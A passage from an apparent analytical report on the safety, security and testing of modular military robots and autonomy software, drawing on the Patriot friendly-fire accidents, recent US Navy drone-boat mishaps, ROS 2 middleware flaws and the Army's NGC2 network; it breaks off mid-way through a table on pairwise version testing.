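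Misunderstood orders are just as hard to catch. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing monitors mainly protect the vehicle from collisions and leaving the road. It proposes checking whether a high-level command would still let the vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. Such a monitor could reject a survey that would drain the drone's battery. But it wouldn't detect that the software had recorded "fifteen metres" when the operator said "fifty" if the drone could complete the mission at either height.

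Researchers are trying to build monitors for these harder cases. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) is about software that predicts when an image detector has missed a person. The paper criticises earlier monitors for relying only on signals from inside the detector. A detector that is confidently wrong may give no internal sign of its error.

Even a fairly accurate monitor of this kind may be hard to use. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 images and misses a person in five of them. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of these misses flags four and fails to flag the fifth. If it also raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the other images, it flags about 500 more. The operator has to find the four real errors among about 504 alerts.

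Erratic behaviour is easier to detect. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, a monitor that measures, among other things, how much a robot's planned actions change from one moment to the next. It could flag a robot that keeps changing direction in unfamiliar surroundings, but a robot that drives steadily towards the boiler would pass this check.

A monitor may also work better if it corrects a learned module's inputs instead of its actions. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compared the two approaches for software that keeps small drones apart when satellite navigation is poor. Both used the same worst-case estimate of the drones' positions. Overriding the software's actions did not measurably improve safety, while feeding it the worst-case positions cut near-collisions by 90 per cent.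 According to the paper, the override didn't help because it looked only one step ahead and discarded multi-step manoeuvres the software had learned.

This result makes it harder to justify swapping modules freely. A braking monitor can stop the robot whatever the navigation program does, but corrected positions help only if the program responds to them well. If the army unit replaces that program, the 90 per cent figure no longer applies, and engineers have to test the new program together with the filter.

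## Failures that arise between systems

Each runtime monitor checks only one machine, so a network can fail even when every monitor works. The danger may come from how the machines respond to one another.

Suppose both drone makers want to keep their aircraft out of other drones' downdraught. The heat-camera drone climbs until it is 10 metres above any nearby aircraft, and the mapping drone climbs until it is 5 metres above. The two meet at a height of 60 metres. The mapping drone climbs to 65, so the heat-camera drone climbs to 75, and the mapping drone then climbs to 80. Each round adds 15 metres, and after four rounds the heat-camera drone has reached 120 metres. If a monitor on each drone enforces a 120-metre ceiling, both drones end up at that height without the vertical gap their makers wanted, even though both monitors worked correctly.

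This is emergent behaviour, because it takes two different drones to start the climb.

### How correct machines fail together

The drones climb because each one responds to the other's movement, and delay makes this kind of feedback worse. Suppose six ground robots carry water along two tracks, and the truck reports once a minute which track is emptier. It reports the north track, so all six robots take it. A minute later it reports the south track, and all six turn round. Each report was accurate when the truck sent it, and each robot made the best choice for a robot travelling alone. If each robot ignored half the reports at random, the group would spread out, but a maker who tests only one robot has no reason to add that behaviour.

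Mismatched assumptions can do harm even when two systems use the same message format and units. The truck's software might show a robot as stopped once the robot confirms a stop command. If the robot confirms as soon as the command arrives, it may still be moving at 10 metres a second and need another 17.5 metres to stop. A firefighter who trusts the screen could step in front of it.

A safety task can also be missed because two system owners each assume the other is handling it. For example, the fire brigade may assume that the rescue office warns every drone about helicopters, while the rescue office assumes that each drone carries its own receiver for aircraft signals. Both follow their own rules, but the drones get no warning when a helicopter arrives. Such gaps are hard to find because neither organization has the missing task on its list.

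### The Tornado and the missing links

Official inquiries have examined two accidents of this kind involving Patriot, a US Army air-defence system. Its software classifies what its radar detects and, in automatic mode, fires unless an operator intervenes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), the batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against missiles that home in on radars.

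On the night of 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as a radar-seeking missile. The battery sent an identification query, received no answer, and fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The table draws on the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

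| | What it had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado crew | A published route, speed and height, which they followed; correctly set identification switches | Any sign that their transponder was not answering |
| Patriot battery | A track coming straight at it that matched the software's criteria for a missile | A full picture of the airspace; one of the two sets of identification codes |
| Neighbouring battery | Voice and data links to battalion headquarters | A way to share all of that with the first battery, which it reached only by radio relay |
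| Airspace planners | Procedures for aircraft returning to base | Routes that took account of where the Patriot batteries could fire |

The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. Investigators thought a better picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado, even without a transponder reply.

The transponder was part of an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, in which an aircraft automatically answers a coded radio query. The battery could send the encrypted query, Mode 4, but nobody had loaded its codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft used. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that might not have triggered a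 warning in the cockpit. Aircrews had a procedure for flying home with a failed transponder, but they could use it only if they knew of the failure.

The inquiry lists the missing Mode 1 codes among eight kinds of contributory factor. But if a single power failure disabled the whole transponder, the codes would have made no difference that night. A second identification signal adds little protection when it depends on the same power supply as the first.

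The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under the existing rules and were not negligent. Because the Tornado's transponder was faulty, the case is not a pure example of correct parts failing together, but the fault led to two deaths only in combination with the other factors.

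### The Hornet and the order to get ready

After the Tornado accident, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that somebody would take a second look before anything fired. The software stayed in automatic mode. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army Research Laboratory's later work on the accidents, describes how this safeguard failed on 2 April. According to Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, events ran as follows:

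1. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare.
3. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired.
4. The interceptor found no missile where it expected one, but it did find a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

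Standby and automatic mode each worked as designed, but together they gave an order to prepare the effect of an order to fire. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

Central Command's summary gives a different account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the Hornet for a missile and notified the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also mistook the jet for a missile. Their reports made the operators at all three places "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered two launches.

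The accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire and whether the radars had detected the aircraft or produced a false track. Hawley explains the mechanism in more detail but wrote 14 years after the event, and the Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. If Central Command's version is right, better links would not have been enough to prevent the error. The battery in the Tornado case lacked outside information, whereas the units in the Hornet case exchanged information and became more confident in a mistake. Both batteries in the Hornet case were Patriots, so they could be wrong for the same reason, and their agreement was weaker evidence than it must have seemed.

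In a third incident, a US F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy system and fired on it, but nobody was hurt. The battery's crew had reportedly left it on automatic while they took cover, and its radar had identified the F-16 as hostile, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

### What changed after 2003

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 identification "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. The major air-defence systems did not share and match their tracks as people had assumed they did, so a battery could be "very much alone". The batteries' largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but the airspace actually contained nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 friendly flights.

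Patriot units fired on 11 targets taken to be missiles, two of which were friendly aircraft. That is about one mistake for every 20,000 friendly flights, but 18 per cent of the engagements. A test that reported only the first figure would have been very misleading about how far to trust the software when it called for a launch.

After the second accident, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came after the rule was imposed. The British inquiry's reviewing commander recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure.

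The US Army later added oversight to the firing decision, trained crews on cases like these, and taught them to question the software's classifications. But by 2017 it had not substantially lengthened the training, and Hawley reports that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

A US Navy accident in December 2024 had several of the same features. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Super Hornet approaching the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and narrowly missed another. The two crew members of the downed aircraft ejected and survived. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports from the Navy's investigation that the cruiser's data link had been failing for weeks. Its IFF was not working either, and the watch team did not know this. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days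 with the carrier's group.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the accident to a lack of joint training, backup and cohesion and does not mention the equipment. The full investigation also covers the equipment, and holds the cruiser's captain responsible. That may be fair, but any other captain would also have needed working identification equipment. A similar accident happened two years later, on 4 December 2026, when a US aircraft shot down an American F-16 through "incorrect targeting", according to *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026).

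### The US Navy's boat tests of 2025

Modular procurement adds another boundary, between the firm that builds a vehicle and the firm that writes its autonomy software. In 2025 the US Navy tested uncrewed boats whose builders and software developers were separate firms, and three tests in three months went wrong.

In May the Navy tried to launch 30 boats that relied on Anduril's Lattice software, but the boats rejected their inputs and idled. Personnel towed them ashore overnight, finishing at nine in the morning, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. Idling is a reasonable default for a single boat that rejects its inputs on open water, but 30 boats idling together are a hazard to other vessels in the exercise.

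Four sailors warned in a routine follow-up report of "continuous operational security violations, safety violations" and complained that Anduril's representatives had misguided the military. They also wrote of an "extreme risk to force" and warned that people could die unless someone promptly fixed and checked the software's settings. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

Anduril defended its method in response to press reports about this and other failures. It acknowledged that "we do fail … a lot" and said the reported incidents were a small part of thousands of tests a year, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that such coverage is what happens "when you disrupt an industry". Accepting frequent test failures is sensible because it helps find faults early. It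 also makes honest advice from the supplier more important, and the sailors had complained about the supplier's advice.

The second accident happened on 23 June in a harbour in California. Support boats were towing several Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, small uncrewed boats built by BlackSea, out to sea with their autonomy switched off. One of them, which ran software from L3Harris, suddenly accelerated, overtook its towboat and capsized it. The captain fell into the water and had no way to control the uncrewed boat, which turned back towards him. Another captain steered between them, and a third boat picked him up.

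The Navy first attributed the capsizing of the support boat to "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, and would not say whether a person or a malfunction had sent it. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), later reported that a safety investigation found an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that released the lock on autonomy mode. Once that mode was on, the software had to keep the unmanned vessel 80 metres from every other object, which was impossible while it was being towed.

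The 80-metre rule makes sense at sea, and towing was a sensible way to get the boat out of the harbour, but nobody seems to have asked what the boat would do if the rule applied during a tow. L3Harris said that the operator did not work for the company and that its software had proved able to control vehicles from different manufacturers. Both statements may be true, but neither fact would have helped the captain. Afterwards, engineers added a physical button that blocks accidental commands and made each boat display its mode prominently. Rival companies also began to share safety lessons. These are good measures against a repeat of the same mistake. The person on the towboat was the first to need a stop control, but Manson's account does not mention one for that position.

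In July 2025, a drone boat stalled during a demonstration off the California coast. While officials tried to fix the software, another drone boat hit its side, flew over the deck and landed back in the water. Saronic had built one boat and BlackSea the other, according to *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters investigation published in Dawn. An anonymous source with direct knowledge blamed this accident and another in June on human error and software failures, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and the outside autonomy software.

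The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. The Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, and the company replied that it "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of its product. The reporting does not establish which company's product caused the collision. The Navy may also have found this hard to determine, because each hull and its software came from separate suppliers and the Navy's own operators were involved.

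### One fault in every machine

The boats failed where different products met. Common-cause failures arise where many machines contain the same product.

Suppose a drone carries three positioning units and can fly safely with any one of them. Each unit fails once in 100 uses. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with a probability of

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or once in a million uses. Now suppose that a tenth of each unit's failures have a cause that affects all three, such as an error in their common software. The chance of that shared failure is

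0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

or once in a thousand uses. The independent failures add less than one in a million to this, so they hardly matter. The drone is about a thousand times more likely to lose its position than the first calculation suggested, and a fourth unit of the same kind would not help. Halving the share of common failures would halve the risk.

The same arithmetic applies when an army installs one module across a fleet. Suppose 200 robots each use the module once a day. If failures are independent, about two robots fail on an average day, and more than ten fail on fewer than one day in 100,000. If a tenth of the failures are shared, about 1.8 robots fail on an ordinary day, but all 200 fail on roughly one day in a thousand. Both fleets average two failures a day in the long run, but the fleet with the shared fault may well record fewer failures for the first couple of years.

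A date can trigger the same failure in many systems at once. The original GPS signal counts weeks with a counter that resets to zero after 1,024 weeks, or about 19.6 years. Receivers that mishandle this reset in the same way will go wrong at the same moment, wherever they are. The Gettysburg investigation led the Navy to a real shared fault. TWZ reports that the Navy's engineers found the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board", and that the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting this and other deficiencies in its ships' combat system.

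An army can limit the damage by buying the module from two suppliers, so that one error disables half the fleet at most. But it must then test and maintain two products, which loses part of the saving that made modules attractive. Two suppliers can also make the same mistake. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers separately write 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A cheaper precaution is to install each update on 20 robots first and wait before updating the rest. This catches errors that appear quickly, but not errors triggered by a later date.

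Shared faults also make agreement between machines weaker evidence. If two programs each wrongly report a survivor in one image out of 20, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about once in 400 images. If two drones run the same program and half of its errors affect both, they will both be wrong about once in 39 images. An operator who sees two markers on the map should therefore know whether they came from different programs or from two copies of the same one.

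### Looking for these hazards in advance

In interface hazard analysis, engineers examine each message, power line and physical contact between systems and ask what the receiver will do if the exchange is missing, late, repeated or wrong. The table applies this method to the position reports that the heat-camera drone sends to the truck.

| Problem | What the truck's map shows | Possible harm | Remedy |
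|---|---|---|---|
| Reports stop | Nothing, because the software deletes a drone after 30 seconds of silence | Operators treat an occupied area as empty | Keep the drone on the map, with a growing circle |
| A report is late | An old position that looks current | Another machine crosses the drone's path | Display the age of each report |
| A report is wrong but valid | A false position | The same, with no warning | Compare with a second source |
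| A new version changes the report | Whatever the old software makes of it | Unknown until someone tests it | Retest both ends before the next flight |

The method is simple, and each owner can do part of it. However, it examines connections one at a time, so it can miss hazards caused by two problems occurring together. With ten connections and five kinds of problem for each, engineers have 50 cases to consider, but those cases form 1,225 pairs. The method can also miss hazards involving two machines that have no connection.

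System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the accident that people want to prevent and works back through everyone and everything that exercises control. Suppose a rescue helicopter has to land in a field near the search:

1. **Name the loss and the hazard.** The loss is an injury to the people on board. The hazard is a drone near the field while the helicopter descends.
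2. **Draw who controls what, and what information comes back.** An operator in the truck directs the drones and receives their positions. The operator also tells the pilot when the field is clear. The fire brigade decides what its drone does when it loses its link. The pilot receives nothing from the drones.
3. **List the ways each instruction could be unsafe.** STPA uses four headings. The operator might fail to say "clear", and a casualty waits. The operator might say it while a drone is near, or say it too early, before a drone has left. Or the clearance might stay in force too long, after a drone has come back.
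4. **Find out how each could happen.** At noon the heat-camera drone loses its link behind a ridge. At 12:00:30 the map deletes it. At 12:00:40 the operator sees an empty field and clears the pilot to land. At 12:01:00 the drone gives up on the link and flies home at eight metres a second, on a straight line that crosses the field 480 metres away. It arrives at 12:02:00, as the helicopter descends.

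Every part works as intended, since the map deletes old positions to avoid misleading anyone and the drone returns home as its maker designed it to. The analysis leads to two rules for the whole team. The operator may not clear the field until every drone has landed or reported from outside it, and no drone's route home may cross the field. The rescue office must also name someone to check those routes.

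Interface hazard analysis would have identified the disappearing drone but could easily have missed the rest, because the drone and the helicopter exchange no messages. STPA takes longer and depends heavily on what the analysts know. If the fire brigade's supplier does not disclose that the drone waits 60 seconds and then flies straight home, the analysts will not find this sequence in the fourth step. The next software update may also change that delay. Neither method estimates how likely an accident is, so engineers still have to decide which of the many possibilities to spend money on.

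Either method could have led analysts to useful questions before the accidents. An analyst who applied STPA's headings to the order "bring your launchers to ready" would have had to ask what it did in automatic mode. For the boats, the analyst would have had to ask what autonomy mode would do during a tow.

### Does modular design loosen the coupling?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. They are also tightly coupled, which means that trouble in one part spreads quickly to the others and leaves no time to stop and think. Perrow added that safety devices can make matters worse because they create new interactions. The standby order before the Hornet accident is an example of a safety measure that did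 this. Hawley calls the Patriot accidents "normal" in Perrow's sense.

Perrow and supporters of modular design mean somewhat different things by "coupling." Perrow's term concerns time and slack while the system is running. Supporters can answer that modules with clean interfaces loosen the coupling, but "low coupling" in MITRE's guide means that engineers can change one module without redesigning another. A route planner that is very easy to replace can still pass a bad route to the ground robot within a tenth of a second.

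Perrow also thought that these systems make contradictory demands on an organisation. Tight coupling requires central control so that everyone acts at once, while surprising interactions require people on the spot who can use their judgement. The Air Force faced this problem when it responded to the Hornet accident by moving the decision to fire up to a central authority. The change protected friendly aircraft but caused a delay that was too long for missile defence.

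Hawley does not think the problem is hopeless, and points to organisations that have a good record in dangerous, complicated work, such as air traffic control, nuclear submarines and carrier flight decks. They train people to stay wary and look for small errors. The Gettysburg was part of a carrier's group, which suggests that the habits of a flight deck do not automatically spread to other ships in the group.

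A better objection to Perrow is that people had foreseen much of the Patriot trouble. According to Government Executive, Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, reported in 1995 that the services used different message formats and different methods of matching radar tracks. Exercises had repeatedly exposed the weakness of IFF. Hawley had described the dangers of automatic operation in a 1992 paper, and a specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him that he had predicted everything that happened. Accidents that follow so many warnings are weak evidence that accidents are inevitable, and suggest instead that organisations leave known faults between systems unrepaired, perhaps because no single programme is responsible for them.

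Modular design helps with that, since an army can replace a bad part once somebody takes responsibility for it. It can also loosen coupling in Perrow's sense if designers use the boundaries to add slack. Making the helicopter wait until every drone has reported might take two minutes, but it breaks the chain of events in the example. However, armed forces often connect their machines to act faster, which removes that slack. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to doubt the software, and the Army had trained them to fire early.

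## Security of open interfaces and outside modules

The failures described so far were accidents, but an attacker could cause many of them on purpose, for example by sending a robot a false position or a harmful update. Modular design affects how hard such attacks are, because it changes how many firms supply the software and how many connections lead into the robot.

### What openness changes

A robot with open interfaces can take new decision software "from any source", as the Army Science Board put it. Open Arsenal reports that the US Air Force also wants its mission-system standard to bring in "non-traditional vendors". Each new supplier is another organisation that an attacker could break into. Suppose attackers compromise one supplier in 200 each year. The chance that a network has at least one compromised supplier in a given year is then 0.5 per cent with one supplier and about 26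 per cent with 60 independent suppliers.

With open interfaces, outside testers can look for flaws, and an army can replace a module whose maker is slow to fix one. The secrecy of a closed design delays attackers, but it also keeps out friendly testers and may not last once someone captures a robot and takes it apart.

Conventional suppliers have had security problems too. Fortune (2016) reported that Pentagon testers had repeatedly warned of vulnerabilities in WIN-T, an earlier Army network from General Dynamics. The testers saw a risk to the entire defence network because so many systems were interconnected. Security therefore depends at least as much on how far an intruder can get after compromising one part as on the number of suppliers.

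### Four points of trust

Authentication means checking the identity of a person, program or firm. Least privilege means giving each of them only the access its task requires. Isolation keeps a compromised part from affecting the rest of the system. The table shows how these defences apply to the program that finds human shapes in the heat-camera drone's images.

| Point of trust | Authentication | Least privilege | Isolation |
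|---|---|---|---|
| Who built the module | The maker proves its identity and lists the outside code it used | The maker can submit only its own module | The fire brigade tests the module on a computer with no link to any robot |
| Who signed the update | The drone checks a digital signature | The maker's signature works only for the shape-finder | The maker keeps its signing key on an offline computer |
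| Which messages it may send | The program presents a certificate when it joins the drone's network | It may report shapes but can't order a turn | It runs on its own processor, away from flight control |
| Who can see the record | Each entry identifies the person or program that acted | Operators can read entries but can't delete them | A copy goes to a computer that the drone can't alter |

Knowing who made a module is a limited guide to what its code contains, because most software includes parts that other people wrote. *From bits to atoms*, a 2026 survey of safety in robots, warns that a compromised supply chain can introduce weaknesses before deployment. If a brigade has a list of the software parts in its drones, it can check within minutes whether they contain a newly discovered flaw, though the list won't reveal flaws that nobody has found yet.

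To sign an update, the maker's computer calculates a short fingerprint of the file and combines it with a secret key. The drone calculates the fingerprint again and uses a matching public key to check the signature. If anyone has changed a single character, the check fails. But a valid signature proves only that somebody with the key signed this exact file. Anyone who stole the key could sign a malicious update, and every drone would accept it. The brigade could reduce this risk by requiring its own second signature, which it would add only after testing the update.

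Limits on messages contain the damage if a bad module gets through. An attacker who controls the shape-finder can't steer the drone, but can still misdirect the ground robot with a false sighting, as the warm boiler did in the earlier example. Encryption doesn't prevent this. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) explains that the security features of the robot software ROS 2 protect messages from eavesdropping and tampering in transit, but don't establish whether the data match the robot's physical surroundings. The operators need a second source to check the data against, such as another kind of sensor.

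Authentication can also block a legitimate command. If the certificate in the firefighter's remote control has expired, the ground robot may reject a stop command as a forgery. Designers could let the robot accept a stop command from anyone, but then anyone with a radio could halt the search. A physical stop button on the robot avoids this problem for people close enough to reach it.

Without the record, investigators of an accident or attack may be unable to tell whether an operator, a faulty planner or an intruder sent the robot forward.

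### Weaknesses in robot middleware

ROS 2 relies on separate middleware to carry its messages. The default is the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a standard that several competing products implement. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) write in *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* that DDS was developed for critical uses in fields such as aerospace and defence. Since 2025, ROS 2 has also fully supported an alternative called Zenoh.

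The security firm Trend Micro examined six widely used DDS products and listed 13 vulnerabilities. Twelve were in the products and one was in the standard, according to Canonical, the developer of the Ubuntu operating system. The flaw in the standard could lead to a common-cause failure, because products from different suppliers can inherit it.

The US cyber security agency, CISA, warned in *Multiple Data Distribution Service (DDS) Implementations (Update A)* (2021) that attackers could use the flaws to overwhelm a device with traffic, obtain information or, in the worst cases, run their own programs on it. The agency knew of no public attack that used them. Both open-source and proprietary products had the flaws, so neither publishing the code nor keeping it secret had prevented them. One supplier, Gurum Networks, didn't respond to the agency's requests to coordinate. Trend Micro now reports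 that the suppliers have patched or mitigated all the flaws, but this protects only robots whose owners have installed the fixes.

ROS 2's optional security features, known together as Secure ROS 2, provide authentication, encryption and control over which program may use which channel. *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes ways to get around these protections. The maintainers acknowledged the flaws and adopted mitigations, including a way to cancel a certificate before it expires. However, a drone that is out of contact won't receive notice of the cancellation and may go on accepting a stolen certificate.

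Later researchers don't consider these features enough. *Securing Swarms* (2025) recommends adding intrusion detection software. *From bits to atoms* says that controlling individual channels is necessary but not sufficient, and points to industrial standards that divide a network into zones with guarded connections between them.

A more basic problem is that many teams never turn on ROS 2's security features, which are off by default according to the ROS 2 documentation's *ROS 2 Security*. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) reports that teams often skip security entirely because of the work of configuring it and managing certificates. The same survey cites a count of 643 DDS services in 34 countries that were reachable from the public internet.

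Even teams that do turn it on face a limit that matters a great deal for modular robots. ROS 2 documentation's *Setting up security* warns that secure communication between different vendors' middleware isn't supported. If the mapping drone and the ground robot use different products, their owners have three options:

- They can leave the messages between the two machines unprotected.
- They can pass messages through a gateway that decrypts and re-encrypts them, which gives an attacker a valuable target.
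- They can agree on a single product, in which case one flaw affects every machine.

An army that replaced the middleware in only one robot would cut that robot off from the others' protected messages, so the army would have to replace it in the whole team at once. This weakens the argument that open standards let an army drop a bad supplier quickly.

### The Army's memo of September 2025

The US Army has had to deal with several of these problems in Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril won a $100 million contract to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms, and said it had a version working in a field test eight weeks later.

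On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat the platform as "very high risk". Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, describes three main problems:

- **Access.** Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever the user's clearance or need.
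- **Logging.** The system kept no record of what users did.
- **Outside applications.** The platform hosted programs that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment.

Each problem made the others worse. An intruder who got in through a flawed application or a stolen password might have been able to read everything and leave no trace. According to Pomerleau in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Chiulli also wrote that there seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

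Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." That may be true, but Chiulli's warning covered the whole system, including other firms' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the Army had helped the supplier put mitigations in place. Collins (2025), in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, took this to mean the risks were gone. A day later, Garciga told Stone that one application probably still had vulnerabilities, and that the firms had fixed many of the other issues within days or weeks.

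The memo is poor evidence about NGC2 today, because it described an early prototype and the Army found the problems before using the system widely. It is better evidence that the builders connected outside applications before they could limit what users saw or record what users did. Those controls are harder to add later. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in December 2025 Congress was considering holding back half of the programme's funding until it had proof that the system worked.

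By August 2026, NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Officials said every application now went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before joining, and that they had excluded vendors who couldn't meet the security requirements. During one test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically quarantined it.

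These measures address the complaint about outside applications. The officials gave Axios less detail about whether users can now see only what they need, or how completely their actions are recorded. They said soldiers now log in once, instead of repeatedly typing long passwords while wearing combat gloves and riding in moving vehicles. This was probably a good change, because people look for ways around security that gets in their way, although a tablet that stays logged in is also more useful to someone who steals it.

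Automatic quarantine needs more care in a robot than on a tablet. If the suspect program is the only one that detects people in a ground robot's path, the robot has to stop or hand control to an operator when that program is quarantined. The Army Science Board wanted real-time responses to intrusions, which would need such a fallback for every module they might shut off.

Chiulli, now the acting chief information officer, also leads a programme for checking new code. According to DefenseScoop's *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* (2026), companies would be able from 23 October to submit software to an isolated environment where AI scans it. The aim is to approve code in minutes instead of months. The Army could be less tempted to skip checks if they are fast. But a scan that found 95 per cent of the flaws in an application with 200 would miss ten, and a well-written malicious program may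 have none. An application that passes should therefore still start with narrow permissions.

NGC2's applications are also much more open to outside companies than the layer through which they share data. In October 2026 the Army announced $93.6 million in contracts for nine companies to build applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). The shared data layer belongs to Anduril, working with Palantir, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported in June. DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026) quotes Anduril as saying that "no single company should control every element" of such a system. But the Army could replace one application far more easily than the data layer, and a flaw in that layer could expose every application.

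### Fast updates, staged release and rollback

Army leaders generally treat delay as the greater danger. One said the biggest risk with NGC2 is "not moving fast enough", according to U.S. Army's *Army leaders*. *The US Army says it's now getting soldiers next-day fixes* reports that soldiers testing the system now get some fixes overnight that would once have taken six months. Fast updates help when attackers already know about a vulnerability, but, as with the Air Force's mission software, the same channel can spread a faulty or tampered-with update just as fast.

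The usual answer is staged release, combined with a way to go back:

1. Engineers install the update on a few robots and watch for failures.
2. If the robots work properly for a set period, a larger group gets the update, and then the rest.
3. If failures exceed an agreed limit, the release stops.
4. The updated robots return to the previous version, which each has kept in separate storage. This is called rollback.

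A robot can also roll back by itself if the new software fails to start properly, though it should do this only while parked.

Suppose an army updates 10 of its 200 robots on the first day, 50 more after three days and the other 140 after seven. If the update is faulty and the fault appears within three days, it reaches 10 robots instead of 200. But if the update is good and closes a security hole, the delay leaves 50 robots exposed for three days and 140 for seven, a total of 50 × 3 + 140 × 7 = 1,130 robot-days that an immediate release would have avoided.

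The first group also reveals only common faults. If a fault has a 5 per cent chance of appearing in each robot each day, a group of ten has a 79 per cent chance of showing it at least once in three days. If the daily chance is one in a thousand, the group's chance falls to 3 per cent. Like the date errors described earlier, a malicious update could remain harmless until every robot has it, so staging does not replace checking who signed the update and limiting what it can do.

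Staging and rollback cost more in the field than in an office:

- **Time on the radio.** A 500-megabyte update takes about 67 minutes over a link that carries one megabit a second. Twelve drones that download it in turn need more than 13 hours, during which the link has little room for anything else.
- **Mixed versions.** For a week, some robots in a team run the old software and others run the new, and each combination may behave differently.
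- **Broken pairs.** If the truck and the drones switched to a new message format together, a drone that rolls back alone may no longer understand the truck.
- **Reopened holes.** The old version still has the flaw that the update fixed. Makers often have robots refuse very old versions so that attackers can't reinstall them, but a maker who sets that limit too early also blocks an honest rollback.

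An army can shorten its exposure to a serious security hole without rushing out new software. It can switch off the affected module, or withdraw its permission to send certain messages, while the repair is prepared and tested. Engineers can check this change faster than a new program, but they must still make sure that no other protection depends on the module. The robot then has to work without it. If the module is a route planner, an operator can drive the ground robot manually for a week, but an army with 200 robots and a few dozen operators would have to park most of them.

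## Testing and approving a system whose parts keep changing

Staged updates leave robots in one team running different versions of the same software, and someone has to decide which combinations are fit to use. Suppose the ground robot in the landslide search has six modules: positioning, obstacle detection, mapping, route planning, radio and vehicle control. With three versions of each in use, the robot could run any of 3⁶, or 729, combinations. At two field tests a day, testers would need a year to try each combination once, and the makers would have released new versions long before then.

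### Testing every pair of versions

Testers can manage with far fewer tests if they try every pair of versions instead of every combination. The saving comes from the fact that a single test covers many pairs. Three modules with two versions each have eight combinations, for example, but these four tests include every pair:

| Test | Obstacle detection | Mapping | Route planning |
|---|---|---|---|
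| 1 | Old | Old | Old |
| 2 | Old | New | New |
| 3 | New | Old | New |
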